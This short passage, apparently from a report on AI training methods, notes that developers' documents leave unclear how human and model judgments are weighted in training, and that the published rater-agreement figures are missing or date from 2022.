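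The developers' documents don't show how much each kind of judgment counts in training. OpenAI says only that its models learn from human-written and model-written examples, and then from rewards that come from "a variety of sources". Neither of its accounts of GPT-4o reports how often raters agree with one another or how often a rater repeats a choice. The agreement figures for InstructGPT's and Anthropic's raters date from 2022.
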